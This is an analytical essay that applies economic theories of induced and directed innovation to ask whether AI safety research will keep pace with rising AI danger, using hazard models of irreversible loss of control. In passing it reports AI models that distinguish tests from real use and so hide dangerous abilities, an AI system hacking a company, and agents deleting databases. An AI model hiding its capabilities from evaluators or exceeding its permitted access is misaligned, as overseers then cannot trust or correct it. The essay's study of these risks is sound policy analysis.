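# Will rising AI risk induce enough safety innovation to keep pace?

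## The claim that safety research will follow the danger

AI safety research is research that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems less likely to cause harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to follow the intentions and instructions of the people who build and use it. Capability research makes systems able to do more, such as writing longer programs or working for hours without supervision. The systems in question are mostly general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The harms it covers range from fraud and cyberattacks to a loss of human control over the systems.

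Some people expect safety research to grow along with AI capability, without government subsidies or mandates. They reason that a more capable system can do more damage, so people will pay more for protection against it, and the money will attract researchers. Economists have studied the same expectation in other fields, measuring for decades how inventors respond when oil becomes expensive, when pollution does harm or when a regulator sets a limit. Their results offer a way to check the claim about AI before the outcome is known.

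Safety research has to keep up with AI models that are improving fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. This growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Time horizons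 measure ability, and danger need not rise in proportion to it.

### Hicks and the dearer input

The economic idea behind the claim goes back to the British economist John Hicks, who tried to explain in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) why so many inventions save labour and so few save capital. He argued that a change in the relative prices of inputs "is itself a spur to invention", and to invention that uses less of whatever has become expensive. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, so labour had become relatively expensive and inventors had looked for ways to use less of it. Hicks allowed that the pattern might be partly an illusion, since machines that displace workers cause friction and get noticed. He also considered whether the mechanical sciences simply lent themselves to labour-saving machinery, but found that unconvincing.

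Economists now call this induced innovation, meaning invention that happens because a price, a cost or a rule has made it more profitable. Hicks contrasted it with "autonomous" invention, which happens regardless of prices. So when safety research and AI danger rise together, some of the research would have appeared anyway. Hicks also noticed that induced inventions differ. A costly fuel-saving device may be worth installing only while fuel is expensive. Another device might have paid for itself at the old price, but nobody knew about it until the price rise prompted people to look.

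In Hicks's example, the employer who hires the labour also pays the wage. It is much less obvious that the owner of a dangerous AI system would bear the consequences of the danger it creates.

### Some terms, with examples from energy

When the price of oil jumped in the 1970s, drivers started wanting cars that burned less of it, even if they knew nothing about Middle Eastern politics. Carmakers only needed to know that drivers wanted such cars. Economists call this a price signal. A higher price shows people that something has become scarcer and gives them a reason to act. Elasticity measures how strongly they respond, as the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. If a 10 per cent rise in energy prices led to 4 per cent more energy-saving inventions, the elasticity would be about 0.4.

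Prices leave out some harms and benefits. The owner of a coal-fired power station pays for the coal but not for the asthma of people downwind. Their asthma is an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than those who make the decision. If the owner fits filters, the cleaner air is a public good, because everybody in the district can breathe it whether or not they helped to pay, and one person's breathing it leaves no less for others. Each resident would therefore like the neighbours to buy the filters. Research is somewhat similar. An engineer who publishes a better way to store electricity helps every competitor who reads the paper, and economists call this unpaid-for benefit a knowledge spillover. Externalities, public goods and spillovers are the main reasons why markets may supply too little protection.

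The terms mitigation and adaptation come from climate policy. Mitigation reduces a danger at its source, as when a utility replaces a coal plant with a wind farm. Adaptation reduces the harm to those exposed to the danger, as when the same utility buries its cables to protect them from worse storms. The utility keeps most of the benefit of buried cables, whereas the benefit of lower emissions is spread across the whole world. In AI, mitigation includes alignment research and training a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks. A bank that secures its own computers against AI-assisted hackers is adapting.

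To test Hicks's idea, economists need to measure invention, which they mostly do by counting patents. A patent application includes a date, an inventor's address and a code for the type of technology, so a researcher can compare the number of solar-cell applications that inventors in one country filed in a given year with the price of oil. Patent offices in many countries have kept such records for decades. Applying also costs money, which screens out ideas that nobody expects to be valuable.

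Patent counts have well-known flaws as a measure of innovation. Firms keep many inventions secret. Most patents are worth very little and a few are worth a fortune, yet each counts as one. Weighting patents by how often later ones cite them only partly corrects this. A patent also doesn't show whether anyone built the invention or whether it did any good. Patents are an even worse measure of AI safety research, because safety researchers tend to publish papers and blog posts or keep their methods inside a company. Patents would miss most of this work, so any count has to use papers, staff or spending instead.

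### The argument in four premises

With these terms the expectation about AI can take the form of an argument:

1. Inventors follow expected profit.
2. Rising AI danger raises the profit from safety for those able to supply it.
3. The response is large enough and fast enough.
4. The money and effort turn into real protection.

Therefore safety keeps pace with the danger without deliberate policy.

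Premise 1 requires only that a fair number of inventors switch to new problems when salaries, grants and customers do, not that inventors be greedy. Some researchers will work on safety out of worry or curiosity. They may well respond to danger too, but we can learn little about them from evidence about oil prices.

Premise 2 depends heavily on the words "for those able to supply it". Outsiders can test a leading model or sell tools for monitoring it, but only its developer can change how it is trained. A danger that frightens the public therefore raises the return to alignment only if the developer gains by dealing with it, through sales, avoided lawsuits and accidents, or the safety of its own staff. Hicks's account included such a link, because higher wages gave employers a direct reason to save labor.

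Premise 3 compares two rates of growth, so safety research could double and still fall behind if the danger quadrupled over the same period. Premise 4 can fail because funded research may not succeed, may produce a test that models learn to pass without otherwise changing their behavior, or may produce a sound method that a hurried developer leaves out of the product.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If one of them is false, AI might still turn out safe for another reason, such as alignment proving easy. The economist Gans, for example, argues that a superintelligent AI would have little cause to attack people who find it too valuable to threaten. That argument would hold even if nobody did any safety research.

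### Who expects safety to keep pace

In 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports that their optimism often came from a belief that AI would develop gradually and that people would fix problems as they found them. Adam Gleave, one of the five, described a feeling among AI researchers that safety work was premature, since nearer the time there would naturally be "100s of times more people working on the problem".

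Rohin Shah, another of the five, stated the view most plainly. He wrote in *Why AI risk might be solved* that the field will see the problems in advance and solve them "because nobody wants to build unaligned AI". He estimated a chance of around 90 per cent that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra effort from people specially concerned with the long-run future. Competition between developers worried him less than it worried most of his colleagues. He thought a developer that went a little faster would gain a little more control over the future but add a little to the risk of extinction, which seemed to him a bad trade for each developer. His argument relies mostly on self-preservation and good sense, and less on profit.

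Others point to profit as a motive for safety work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and what corporate customers want. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. A Salesforce manager told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Anthropic's model was more secure. Amodei argued that selling to businesses gives a company incentives closer to safety than relying on consumers' attention, which gives it a reason to make its products addictive.

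Hobbhahn makes a commercial version of this argument in *The case for AGI safety products*. He works at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that was becoming a for-profit public benefit corporation. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means systems that can automate AI safety research, running projects that would take a human expert six months or more. His main example of a product is software that monitors AI agents. Companies already want to stop their agents from leaking private data, and some users have had failures such as an agent deleting a database. He reasons that a firm that learns to catch such failures for thousands of customers also learns something about catching rarer, more serious ones, provided that future systems resemble today's. He thinks safety could plausibly become a market comparable to IT security, which he puts at 5 to 10 per cent of the IT market, but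 concedes that the figure could be much lower or much higher. *AI safety needs startups* makes a similar case, arguing that large organisations know how to budget for safety once it is something they can buy.

A reader who commented on Hobbhahn's essay called the mechanism a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is what developers lose by making a system safe, and a negative one means they gain overall. The camp's best short argument for this is that nobody can hand important work to a system they don't trust, so the more work systems become capable of doing, the greater the reward for making them trustworthy.

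### Who denies it

Few doubters deny that danger prompts some safety work. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, even describes a feedback loop much like the optimists' one. When developers spend too little on safety, public failures raise awareness of the risk, and spending then increases. Its example is the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI system hacked a company, and after which AI companies saw much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. The essay attributes the incident to OpenAI's safety effort falling behind the rising need.

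But such a loop depends on failures that people survive. The essay adds that once AI systems are able to take over, too little safety leads to a takeover instead of a warning. Shah's optimism depends on the same condition. He expected gradual progress, in which systems fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones. For a world of sudden jumps, he gave a 70 per cent chance of doom, though he called that number far less certain than his others.

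Developers may also respond to a warning without fixing the underlying problem. According to Bergal, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been pessimistic, generally think that people will have an incentive to "hack around" a problem and redeploy the system. In Shah's summary of the disagreement, most machine-learning researchers expect to try many things until something works, while the pessimists reply that trial and error will produce solutions that only appear to work. Gleave, though optimistic, did not expect the field to concentrate on reliable systems until it faced very strong outside or commercial pressure.

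Customers also don't necessarily pay for the kind of safety that matters most. In the same article that reports Amodei's view on trust, Kahn writes that Anthropic was winning business customers largely because its models did better than rivals' at the tasks those customers cared about, especially coding. Another commenter on Hobbhahn's essay, who was considering building safety monitors, worried that they might in practice be "things that make AI more reliable" for commercial use, which a capability team with no interest in safety would build anyway. Hobbhahn too argues that the market will not solve safety on its own, and that purely profit-driven firms would make worse safety products than firms whose founders care about extreme risks. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei also worried, while at his previous employer, OpenAI, that rapid scaling combined with market incentives could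 undermine safety.

Oil buyers can see when the price rises, but people may not recognize the danger from AI in time to respond to it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go undetected before release.

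Doubters argue that buyers pay to remove faults they can see and would suffer from themselves. In their view, the worst faults of advanced AI may stay hidden until they cause harm, and that harm would fall mostly on people who neither bought nor sold the AI.

Very little of this dispute is about computer science. Bergal said that economists or sociologists might be better able than safety researchers to answer the questions raised by the optimists' reasons. Shah and Paul Christiano, another of the five, told the interviewers that evidence on how institutions had handled comparable problems could change their minds.

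## What it would mean for safety to keep pace

Safety keeping pace with AI could mean three things. Safety research might keep a constant share of resources, so that a developer that puts 5 per cent of its computing power into safety this year does the same next year. The danger might stop growing, so that a catastrophe is no more likely next month than this month. Or, as economists would suggest, spending on safety might reach the point where a further dollar buys only a dollar's worth of protection. The optimists' expectation is closest to the second meaning.

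### Three tests that can disagree

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) describes a case in which safety research keeps its share of compute while the danger rises sharply. (Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is not the Gans mentioned earlier.) His model follows an AI developer through a "takeoff period", from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The developer divides its compute (its chips and the data centres and electricity that run them) between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research gets 5 per cent throughout. Total compute doubles every six months, so after 18 months safety research has eight times as much as it started with.

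The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan measures its likelihood as a hazard, the monthly rate at which it would occur given that it has not occurred yet. Over the 18 months, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20. If it stayed at the final rate for one more month, the chance of catastrophe during that month would be about 70 per cent.

The hazard can also fall when safety's share of compute drops to zero. Suppose the developer stops all its research and uses every chip to serve customers. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no compute of its own, because developers learn from studying the models they have already deployed. Safety knowledge therefore keeps growing while capability stays the same.

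The world can fail the third test even when the hazard is steady. If a developer could spend $1 million to cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point, that cut would be worth $10 million on average, so the world would be spending too little on safety. Spending could also be about right while the hazard rises, if the new systems are very valuable and another $1 million would buy hardly any protection.

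To apply this test, somebody has to decide how much safety is worth relative to other goods. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates how much safety a developer could gain by taking compute from customers. If customers give up services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the takeoff period, and the developer uses more of the extra safety compute early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. Most people would probably accept that trade, but Gan does not put a value on either the lost services or the lower risk, so the model cannot be used to decide how much compute to move.

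Public commitments tend to specify a share of resources. OpenAI, for example, pledged in 2023 to spend 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far on aligning superintelligent AI. An auditor could check such a share, whereas nobody can measure a hazard directly. But a developer could fully honour the pledge and still end up like the one in Gan's first example.

Even if safety keeps pace in the second sense, so that the hazard stays level, the cumulative chance of catastrophe keeps rising. At a hazard of 1 per cent a month, it is about 11 per cent over a year and 70 per cent over ten years. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, gives 1 per cent a month as an example of a cap for each company in its proposals for regulation.

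### The condition for a level hazard

In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the hazard follows this equation:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

F is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and dF/dt is the speed at which it rises. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which builds up with every month of use. The term k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with each increase in capability, so the equation multiplies it by dF/dt. Together the two terms in the bracket give the danger before any protection.

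S is the stock of safety knowledge. Gan measures it by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard. S can therefore grow a lot from one good idea and not at all from a thousand papers that make no system safer.

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the multiplication into a subtraction:

ln(hazard) = ln(raw danger) − S

The hazard stays level only if S grows as fast as the logarithm of the raw danger. Each time the raw danger doubles, safety research has to halve the hazard once more.

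If the raw danger grows by a constant percentage each year, S only has to grow by a constant amount each year to meet this condition. A field that produced halvings at a steady rate could keep pace with this exponential growth indefinitely, without growing exponentially itself. But each halving must be no harder to find than the one before. Patent evidence from energy research, where new inventions became harder to build on, gives some reason to doubt that.

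In Gan's calibration, a month of safety research at the 5 per cent share adds 0.086 to S. A year adds 1.03, which cuts the hazard to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be. The raw danger could therefore grow about 2.8-fold in a year, doubling roughly every eight months, without raising the hazard.

In Gan's scenario the raw danger grows much faster than that. Without any safety research, the hazard would reach 5.6 a month by the end, about 1,200 times its starting value. To cancel this, S would have to reach about 7.1, but the developer accumulates only 1.55. Moving all the compute into safety wouldn't close the gap, because returns diminish. Twenty times the compute speeds up learning only 2.74 times, enough to bring S to about 4.2 in 18 months. To keep the hazard constant, a developer would have to advance more slowly. Slowing down shrinks the second term in the bracket and leaves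 more months for learning, although the models already in use remain dangerous in the meantime.

All of these figures are illustrative. The AI Futures Project judged that full-speed development would carry a 75 per cent risk and that a strict regime of outside safety assessments would cut it to about 40 per cent. Gan treated the strict regime as a 12-month pause at the start and solved for the safety productivity that would produce the drop. The 1.03 is therefore calculated from a forecaster's judgment, and it changes a good deal with that judgment. If the pause would have cut the risk only to 60 per cent, the raw danger could grow just 2.2-fold a year before the hazard rose. If the pause would have cut the risk to 6 per cent, the raw danger could grow nearly eightfold. Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

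Two other assumptions affect the results in opposite directions. The calibration optimistically treats safety knowledge as never going stale, so a method that works on today's models protects equally well against much stronger ones. Safety learning also depends on safety's share of compute and does not benefit when total compute grows, though capability research does. If safety researchers learn more from larger experiments, a constant share would do better than Gan's figures suggest.

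### How much effort the danger calls forth

The condition says how much safety research is needed. Whether rising danger would bring that much forward is a separate matter, and a simple rule for the response looks like this:

effort = constant × (pass-through × expected harm)^elasticity

Expected harm is the hazard multiplied by the damage a catastrophe would do. Pass-through is the share of that harm the developer would bear. For now, we assume the response is immediate.

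No one has estimated this elasticity for AI safety. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003) reports an elasticity of 0.354 for energy patents with respect to energy prices, which is a reasonable stand-in. With that elasticity, doubling the pressure multiplies effort by 2^0.354, or about 1.28.

A constant pass-through lowers a developer's effort but doesn't change the rate at which that effort grows with expected harm. If a developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, its effort is 0.1^0.354, or 44 per cent, of what it would be if the developer bore all of it. If the expected harm then doubles, the developer's own expected loss also doubles, and its effort rises by the same 28 per cent as before.

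The lower level of effort still reduces safety, because knowledge builds up from effort. Suppose a developer that bore all of the harm would do enough research to add 1.03 to S each year. If knowledge grows in proportion to effort, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm adds only 0.46. The raw danger can then grow only about 1.6-fold a year without raising the hazard, instead of 2.8-fold.

A cap on losses works differently. Suppose the owners of a company worth $100 billion can lose the company but nothing more. If an accident does $50 billion of damage, they might have to pay for all of it. If it does $100 billion, they lose the whole company, and if it does $10 trillion, they still lose only $100 billion, or 1 per cent of the harm. Once the damage exceeds the cap, a more likely catastrophe still gives them more reason to invest in safety, but a bigger one doesn't. Both problems affect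 the three developers in Gan's model of competition, since each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds and can lose no more than its own stake.

The self-preservation motive Shah relied on is also capped. An engineer who would die in an accident has a strong reason to prevent it, but the personal loss is no greater if a million other people would die too.

Under the response rule, effort increases as the hazard rises, so S grows faster. Eventually S grows as fast as the logarithm of the raw danger, and the hazard levels off. Any positive elasticity, however small, is enough for this if effort can grow without limit and each halving takes the same amount of effort.

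But the hazard may level off at a very high level. With an elasticity of 0.354, doubling safety effort takes about seven times the pressure, so if the raw danger grew twice as fast, the hazard would level off at about seven times the level. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm would let the hazard settle at ten times the level that a developer bearing all of it would. Effort is also limited. In Gan's scenario, putting all compute into safety offsets one doubling of the raw danger every 2.9 months, so no incentive could keep the hazard from rising if the raw danger doubled faster than that.

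### Popp's numbers against a 3.6-month doubling

Inventors don't respond all at once, either. They can't tell whether a price rise will last, and Popp assumes that they base their expectations on a weighted average of past prices, in which each year counts 0.829 times as much as the year after it. After a lasting price rise, 17 per cent of the full response arrives in the first year, half within about 3.7 years and 61 per cent within five years.

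Suppose the pressure on AI developers to invest in safety doubled permanently, and they responded as energy inventors did. They would produce about 4 per cent more safety invention after one year, 16 per cent more after five, and 28 per cent more in the long run.

If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported, they would grow tenfold during the first year of the response and double twelve times by the time half of it had arrived. Popp concludes from his estimates that innovation "responds quickly to incentives". That is fair for energy, since power stations last for decades, but five years is a very long time in AI.

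Considering only a single doubling of pressure may understate the case for safety, because the pressure would presumably keep rising. If it grew tenfold every year, safety effort that responded with Popp's elasticity would grow about 2.3-fold every year. The delay would not slow this growth in the long run, but developers would be responding, on average, to the pressure of nearly five years earlier, so their effort would be about a fiftieth of what an immediate response would give.

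Popp's delay would therefore do much more harm in AI than in energy, because the pressure people are responding to grows faster. If the pressure had grown by 10 per cent a year, the same delay would have reduced the effort by only about 15 per cent.

If the raw danger itself doubled every 3.6 months, S would have to grow by 0.19 a month to keep the hazard constant, more than twice the rate in Gan's calibration. Gan's formula for learning implies that a developer would need to put about 60 per cent of its compute into safety to reach that rate.

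### Why task length is a poor measure of danger

There is no good reason to think that the raw danger doubles every 3.6 months. An agent that can do a week of programming may be harmless if it does what it is told and has no access to anything important, while a less capable agent with the password to a bank's servers may be dangerous.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard as those that take half an hour. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

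Horizons also appear to be shorter for work inside companies than the tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. That slower growth matters for the comparison with Popp's delay, which depends more on how fast horizons grow than on how long they are.

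The condition depends heavily on how danger rises with task length. If danger rises in proportion to task length, S has to grow by 0.19 a month. But perhaps each doubling of task length adds the same amount of danger. After ten doublings, the next would then raise danger by only 10 per cent or so, and S would need to grow by less than 0.03 a month, about a third of the rate in Gan's calibration. With the same trend in time horizons, safety would fall far behind in the first case and keep up easily in the second. Safety could fall even further behind if an ability such as evading human control appeared suddenly.

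### Why AI safety may respond faster than energy research did

Popp's delay arises because human inventors have to notice a change and believe it will last. They may also have to retrain, find funding or move to another employer. A developer that uses AI agents for research could assign a thousand of them to a safety problem the same afternoon.

AI has already sped up AI research, by about a factor of two according to Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026). Davidson says a shortage of compute for experiments has not yet held back this speedup, though he thinks it still might. He was commenting on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't properly check that report's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them.

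Safety research may gain less than this, because AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check automatically, and much safety work is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its researchers score the results. The researchers judged none of them useful. Designing such tests is a large part of safety research, and this evidence suggests that people still have to do it.

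Faster research also advances both safety and capabilities. If AI doubled the speed of both kinds of research, the developer would reach each level of capability in half the time, with the same amount of safety knowledge as before. It would spend fewer months exposed to danger at each level, but it would take the risky steps twice as fast, and the monthly hazard at each level would be higher.

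## When scarcity or danger steers research, and in which direction

If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, safety narrows the gap only when developers move people and computing power towards it. The theory of directed technical change explains which technologies researchers work on. It grew out of Hicks's idea that inventors try to use less of whatever has become expensive. In the modern version, inventors sometimes instead make plentiful inputs more productive.

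### Nordhaus's doubts and the reply

In the 1960s several economists turned Hicks's remark into mathematical models, which Acemoglu (2001) recounts in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*. A firm in these models could make its workers or its capital more productive, but a larger gain for one meant a smaller gain for the other. It chose the mix that cut its costs fastest at that moment. If wages made up 70 per cent of costs, a 1 per cent gain in labour productivity cut costs by 0.7 per cent, while the same gain for capital cut them by only 0.3 per cent, so the firm favoured saving labour, much as Hicks had said.

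William Nordhaus criticised this approach in 1973. Like Paul Samuelson before him, he doubted its assumption that firms pursue the fastest immediate cut in costs rather than profit. He also objected that the theory took the existing stock of knowledge as given, so it could not really explain the path technology followed.

*Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) explains why the modellers could not simply add profit to their equations. A firm that doubled its workers, its machines and the productivity of both would produce four times as much. At fixed prices it would always gain by growing, so a model with many competing firms had no equilibrium. Interest in the subject faded during the 1970s.

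The reply came from growth theory around 1990, when Paul Romer and others modeled inventors separately from the firms that use their inventions. The inventor has a monopoly on the new machine and charges more than it costs to make, and the profit pays for the research. In papers of 1998 and 2002, Acemoglu let such inventors choose which technology to improve. They choose by comparing profits, which answers the objection about motive, and their discoveries add to the knowledge that later inventors use. But the results then depend on how far the benefits of progress in one field are confined to that field, and Acemoglu conceded in 2001 that the existing data could not determine this.

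### Price against market size

Suppose an inventor can design machines for skilled workers or for unskilled ones. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, identifies two forces on that choice. The price effect draws research towards the scarce kind of worker, whose products sell for more. The market-size effect draws it towards the abundant kind, because more workers need more machines. In his 2001 version the comparison is:

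profit from skilled machines / profit from unskilled machines = (p_Z / p_L)^(1/β) × (Z / L)

Z and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, p_Z and p_L are the prices of what they make, and β is the share of income that goes to workers instead of machines. The first term is Hicks's price effect, and the second is the market-size effect.

The two forces oppose each other. When skilled workers become more numerous, their products become cheaper. How much cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily the economy can replace one kind of worker with the other. Above 1 the two are substitutes, like butter and margarine. Below 1 they are complements, like cars and tyres. For a given state of technology, the price term shrinks in proportion to (Z/L)^(−1/σ), so relative profit varies with:

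(Z / L)^(1 − 1/σ)

Suppose the number of skilled workers doubles. If σ is 2, the price term falls to 0.71 of its old value while the market doubles, so machines for skilled workers become 1.41 times as profitable as before, relative to machines for unskilled workers. Inventors then shift towards machines for skilled workers, who have become more abundant. If σ is 0.5, the price term falls to a quarter of its old value, so relative profit halves and inventors shift towards machines for unskilled workers, who have become relatively scarce. If σ is 1, the two effects cancel.

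Acemoglu uses the market-size effect to explain a puzzle about American wages. In the 1970s, the supply of graduates rose sharply and their pay advantage fell, as one would expect. In the 1980s, their pay advantage rose steeply, although graduates were more plentiful than ever. He argues that inventors had by then designed technology for the larger graduate workforce. A rival explanation is that any new technology needs educated people to run it, and wage data alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

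### How research stays on a dirty path

In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues applied the theory to pollution. Their model economy produces goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as electricity from wind and from coal. At the start of each period, every researcher picks one of the two inputs and tries to improve a machine used to produce it. A researcher who succeeds gets a one-period patent.

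Existing knowledge adds a third term to the profit ratio. A researcher improves on the best machine so far, and a given percentage improvement is worth more on a good machine than on a poor one. Prices still draw researchers towards the backward technology, but market size and existing knowledge both draw them towards the advanced one when the inputs are substitutes. If research is equally productive in both sectors, the three terms combine, apart from a small correction for progress within the period, into:

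clean profit / dirty profit ≈ (A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

A_c and A_d are the average quality of clean and dirty technology, ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, and α is the share of income spent on machines. When ε is above 1, the exponent is positive, so research goes to the better technology and improves it further. Researchers therefore tend to keep working where knowledge has already built up, which economists call path dependence.

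This numerical example uses Acemoglu and colleagues' values of α = 1/3, ε = 3 and 2 per cent annual progress in whichever technology gets the researchers. The exponent is then 4/3. The example also assumes that clean technology starts half as good as dirty technology.

| Year | Clean quality relative to dirty, no policy | Clean profit relative to dirty, no policy | Clean quality relative to dirty, all research clean | Clean profit relative to dirty, before subsidy |
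|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 35 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher working on clean technology would at first earn 40 per cent of what one working on dirty technology earns, so everybody works on dirty technology. Ten years later, the figure is 30 per cent. Clean technology only has to start behind for this to happen, even if it has as much potential as dirty technology and nobody is hostile to it.

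The elasticity of 3 is realistic for energy. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) cites two studies with estimates between 2 and 3, and two others with values above 3 for electricity.

### What a temporary subsidy can do

In the numerical case, a government could move every researcher to clean technology with a subsidy that topped up clean profits by a little over 150 per cent. After 35 years the two technologies would be level, and research would stay clean without the subsidy. If the government waited ten years, it would need a subsidy of about 230 per cent for 45 years, and clean technology would catch up in year 55.

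Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a carbon tax to reduce current emissions, alongside the subsidy to change future technology. A high enough tax could do both, but at a considerable cost. In one of their simulations, with ε = 10, the tax had to start 40 times higher without the subsidy than with it.

The subsidy helps even when polluters pay for their pollution, because inventors earn nothing from the later inventions that build on theirs. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous point out that this loss is greater for clean technology if it will dominate in the future. Much of the value of a better solar panel lies in the panels that other people will develop from it, whereas a better gas turbine provides most of its benefit soon.

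The subsidy can be temporary only if the clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of at least 1.5 when α = 1/3) and the environment starts in good enough condition to survive the transition. If the elasticity is between 1 and 1.5, regulation has to be permanent, because better clean technology makes the economy richer and so increases the use of dirty inputs too.

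Scarcity and danger have different effects in this model. If the dirty input uses up a resource such as oil, the resource becomes more expensive, which can push researchers into clean technology without government intervention, though the switch may come too late. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a later model, calibrated on data from energy firms, in which it came too late to avoid large climate damage.

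Pollution has no such effect by itself. Acemoglu and colleagues also tried a version in which environmental damage makes workers in both sectors less productive. This gave researchers no more reason to choose clean technology, because the damage hurt both sectors alike. Without intervention, the economy ended either in environmental disaster or with consumption shrinking towards zero. Even a very large danger therefore steers research only if it makes protective work more profitable than the alternative.

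### When bad conditions attract protective research

Farming offers a more hopeful case, because farmers who buy heat-resistant seed protect their own crops. Moscona and Sastry (2022), in *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?*, model a company that sells improved seed to farms in better and worse climates. The company invests more when farmers will pay more for an improvement, so the effect of a worse climate depends on whether it makes an improvement more or less valuable to them.

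In their notation, G(A, θ) is the productivity of the seed, where A is how well the climate suits the crop and θ is the quality of the technology. Technology is a substitute for a good climate if a better climate lowers the value of improving the technology (∂²G/∂A∂θ is negative), and a complement if a better climate raises that value.

Suppose drought-resistant seed adds 1 tonne per hectare in a normal year and 3 tonnes in a dry one. If dry years go from one in ten to one in two, the average gain rises from 1.2 to 2 tonnes. The seed substitutes for rain, so a seed company has more reason to improve it. The same change cuts the average gain from a high-yield seed that adds 3 tonnes in a normal year and 1 in a dry one from 2.8 to 2 tonnes, so if crop prices don't change, research moves away from the crop harmed by drought towards crops that still do well, and the average damage grows.

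A bad climate can raise the crop's price by making it scarce. If the price rises by half, those 2 tonnes are worth as much as 3 tonnes were before, so the company has more reason to improve even the high-yield seed. More research can then lower average losses but leave farms more vulnerable to each further worsening of the weather, because they have come to rely on seed that needs rain. Moscona and Sastry also consider a company that can work on both kinds of seed. For that company, a worse climate shifts effort from the high-yield kind to the resistant kind. Their data on American crops fit the substitute case.

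Their basic model is a poor guide to much of AI safety because the farmer who suffers the damage is also the customer. The market's only flaw in the model is the seed company's monopoly, which leads to too little research but never to research in the wrong direction. A bank buying defences against AI-assisted hackers is in much the same position as the farmer, since more attacks make each improvement in its defences worth more. The comparison doesn't extend to a developer deciding whether to make its own model less useful to those hackers.

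### Safety that sells the product and safety that doesn't

Optimists argue that nobody hands important work to a system they don't trust, which in effect treats capability and reliability as complements. A perfectly reliable agent that can do nothing is also worthless, so profit draws researchers to whichever of the two is limiting the product. In the complement case of Acemoglu and colleagues, research first goes to the less advanced technology until it catches up, and then both grow at the same rate.

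This is the optimists' best theoretical support, and it applies to a good deal of useful work. Yet in the same complement case the environment still collapses, because the economy can grow only if dirty production grows too. That outcome isn't inevitable for AI, since safety research can make a capable model itself less dangerous. But equal growth doesn't guarantee that the hazard stays constant, because customers may not pay enough for reliability to offset the underlying danger.

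Some safeguards protect only strangers, such as one that stops a model from helping someone design a weapon. If a developer's sales grow tenfold, a 1 per cent improvement in the model's capabilities earns it ten times as much as before, but such a safeguard still earns nothing unless the developer would bear part of the harm. Similarly, Acemoglu and colleagues note that inventions that help the whole environment recover are pure public goods, so nobody works on them without government intervention.

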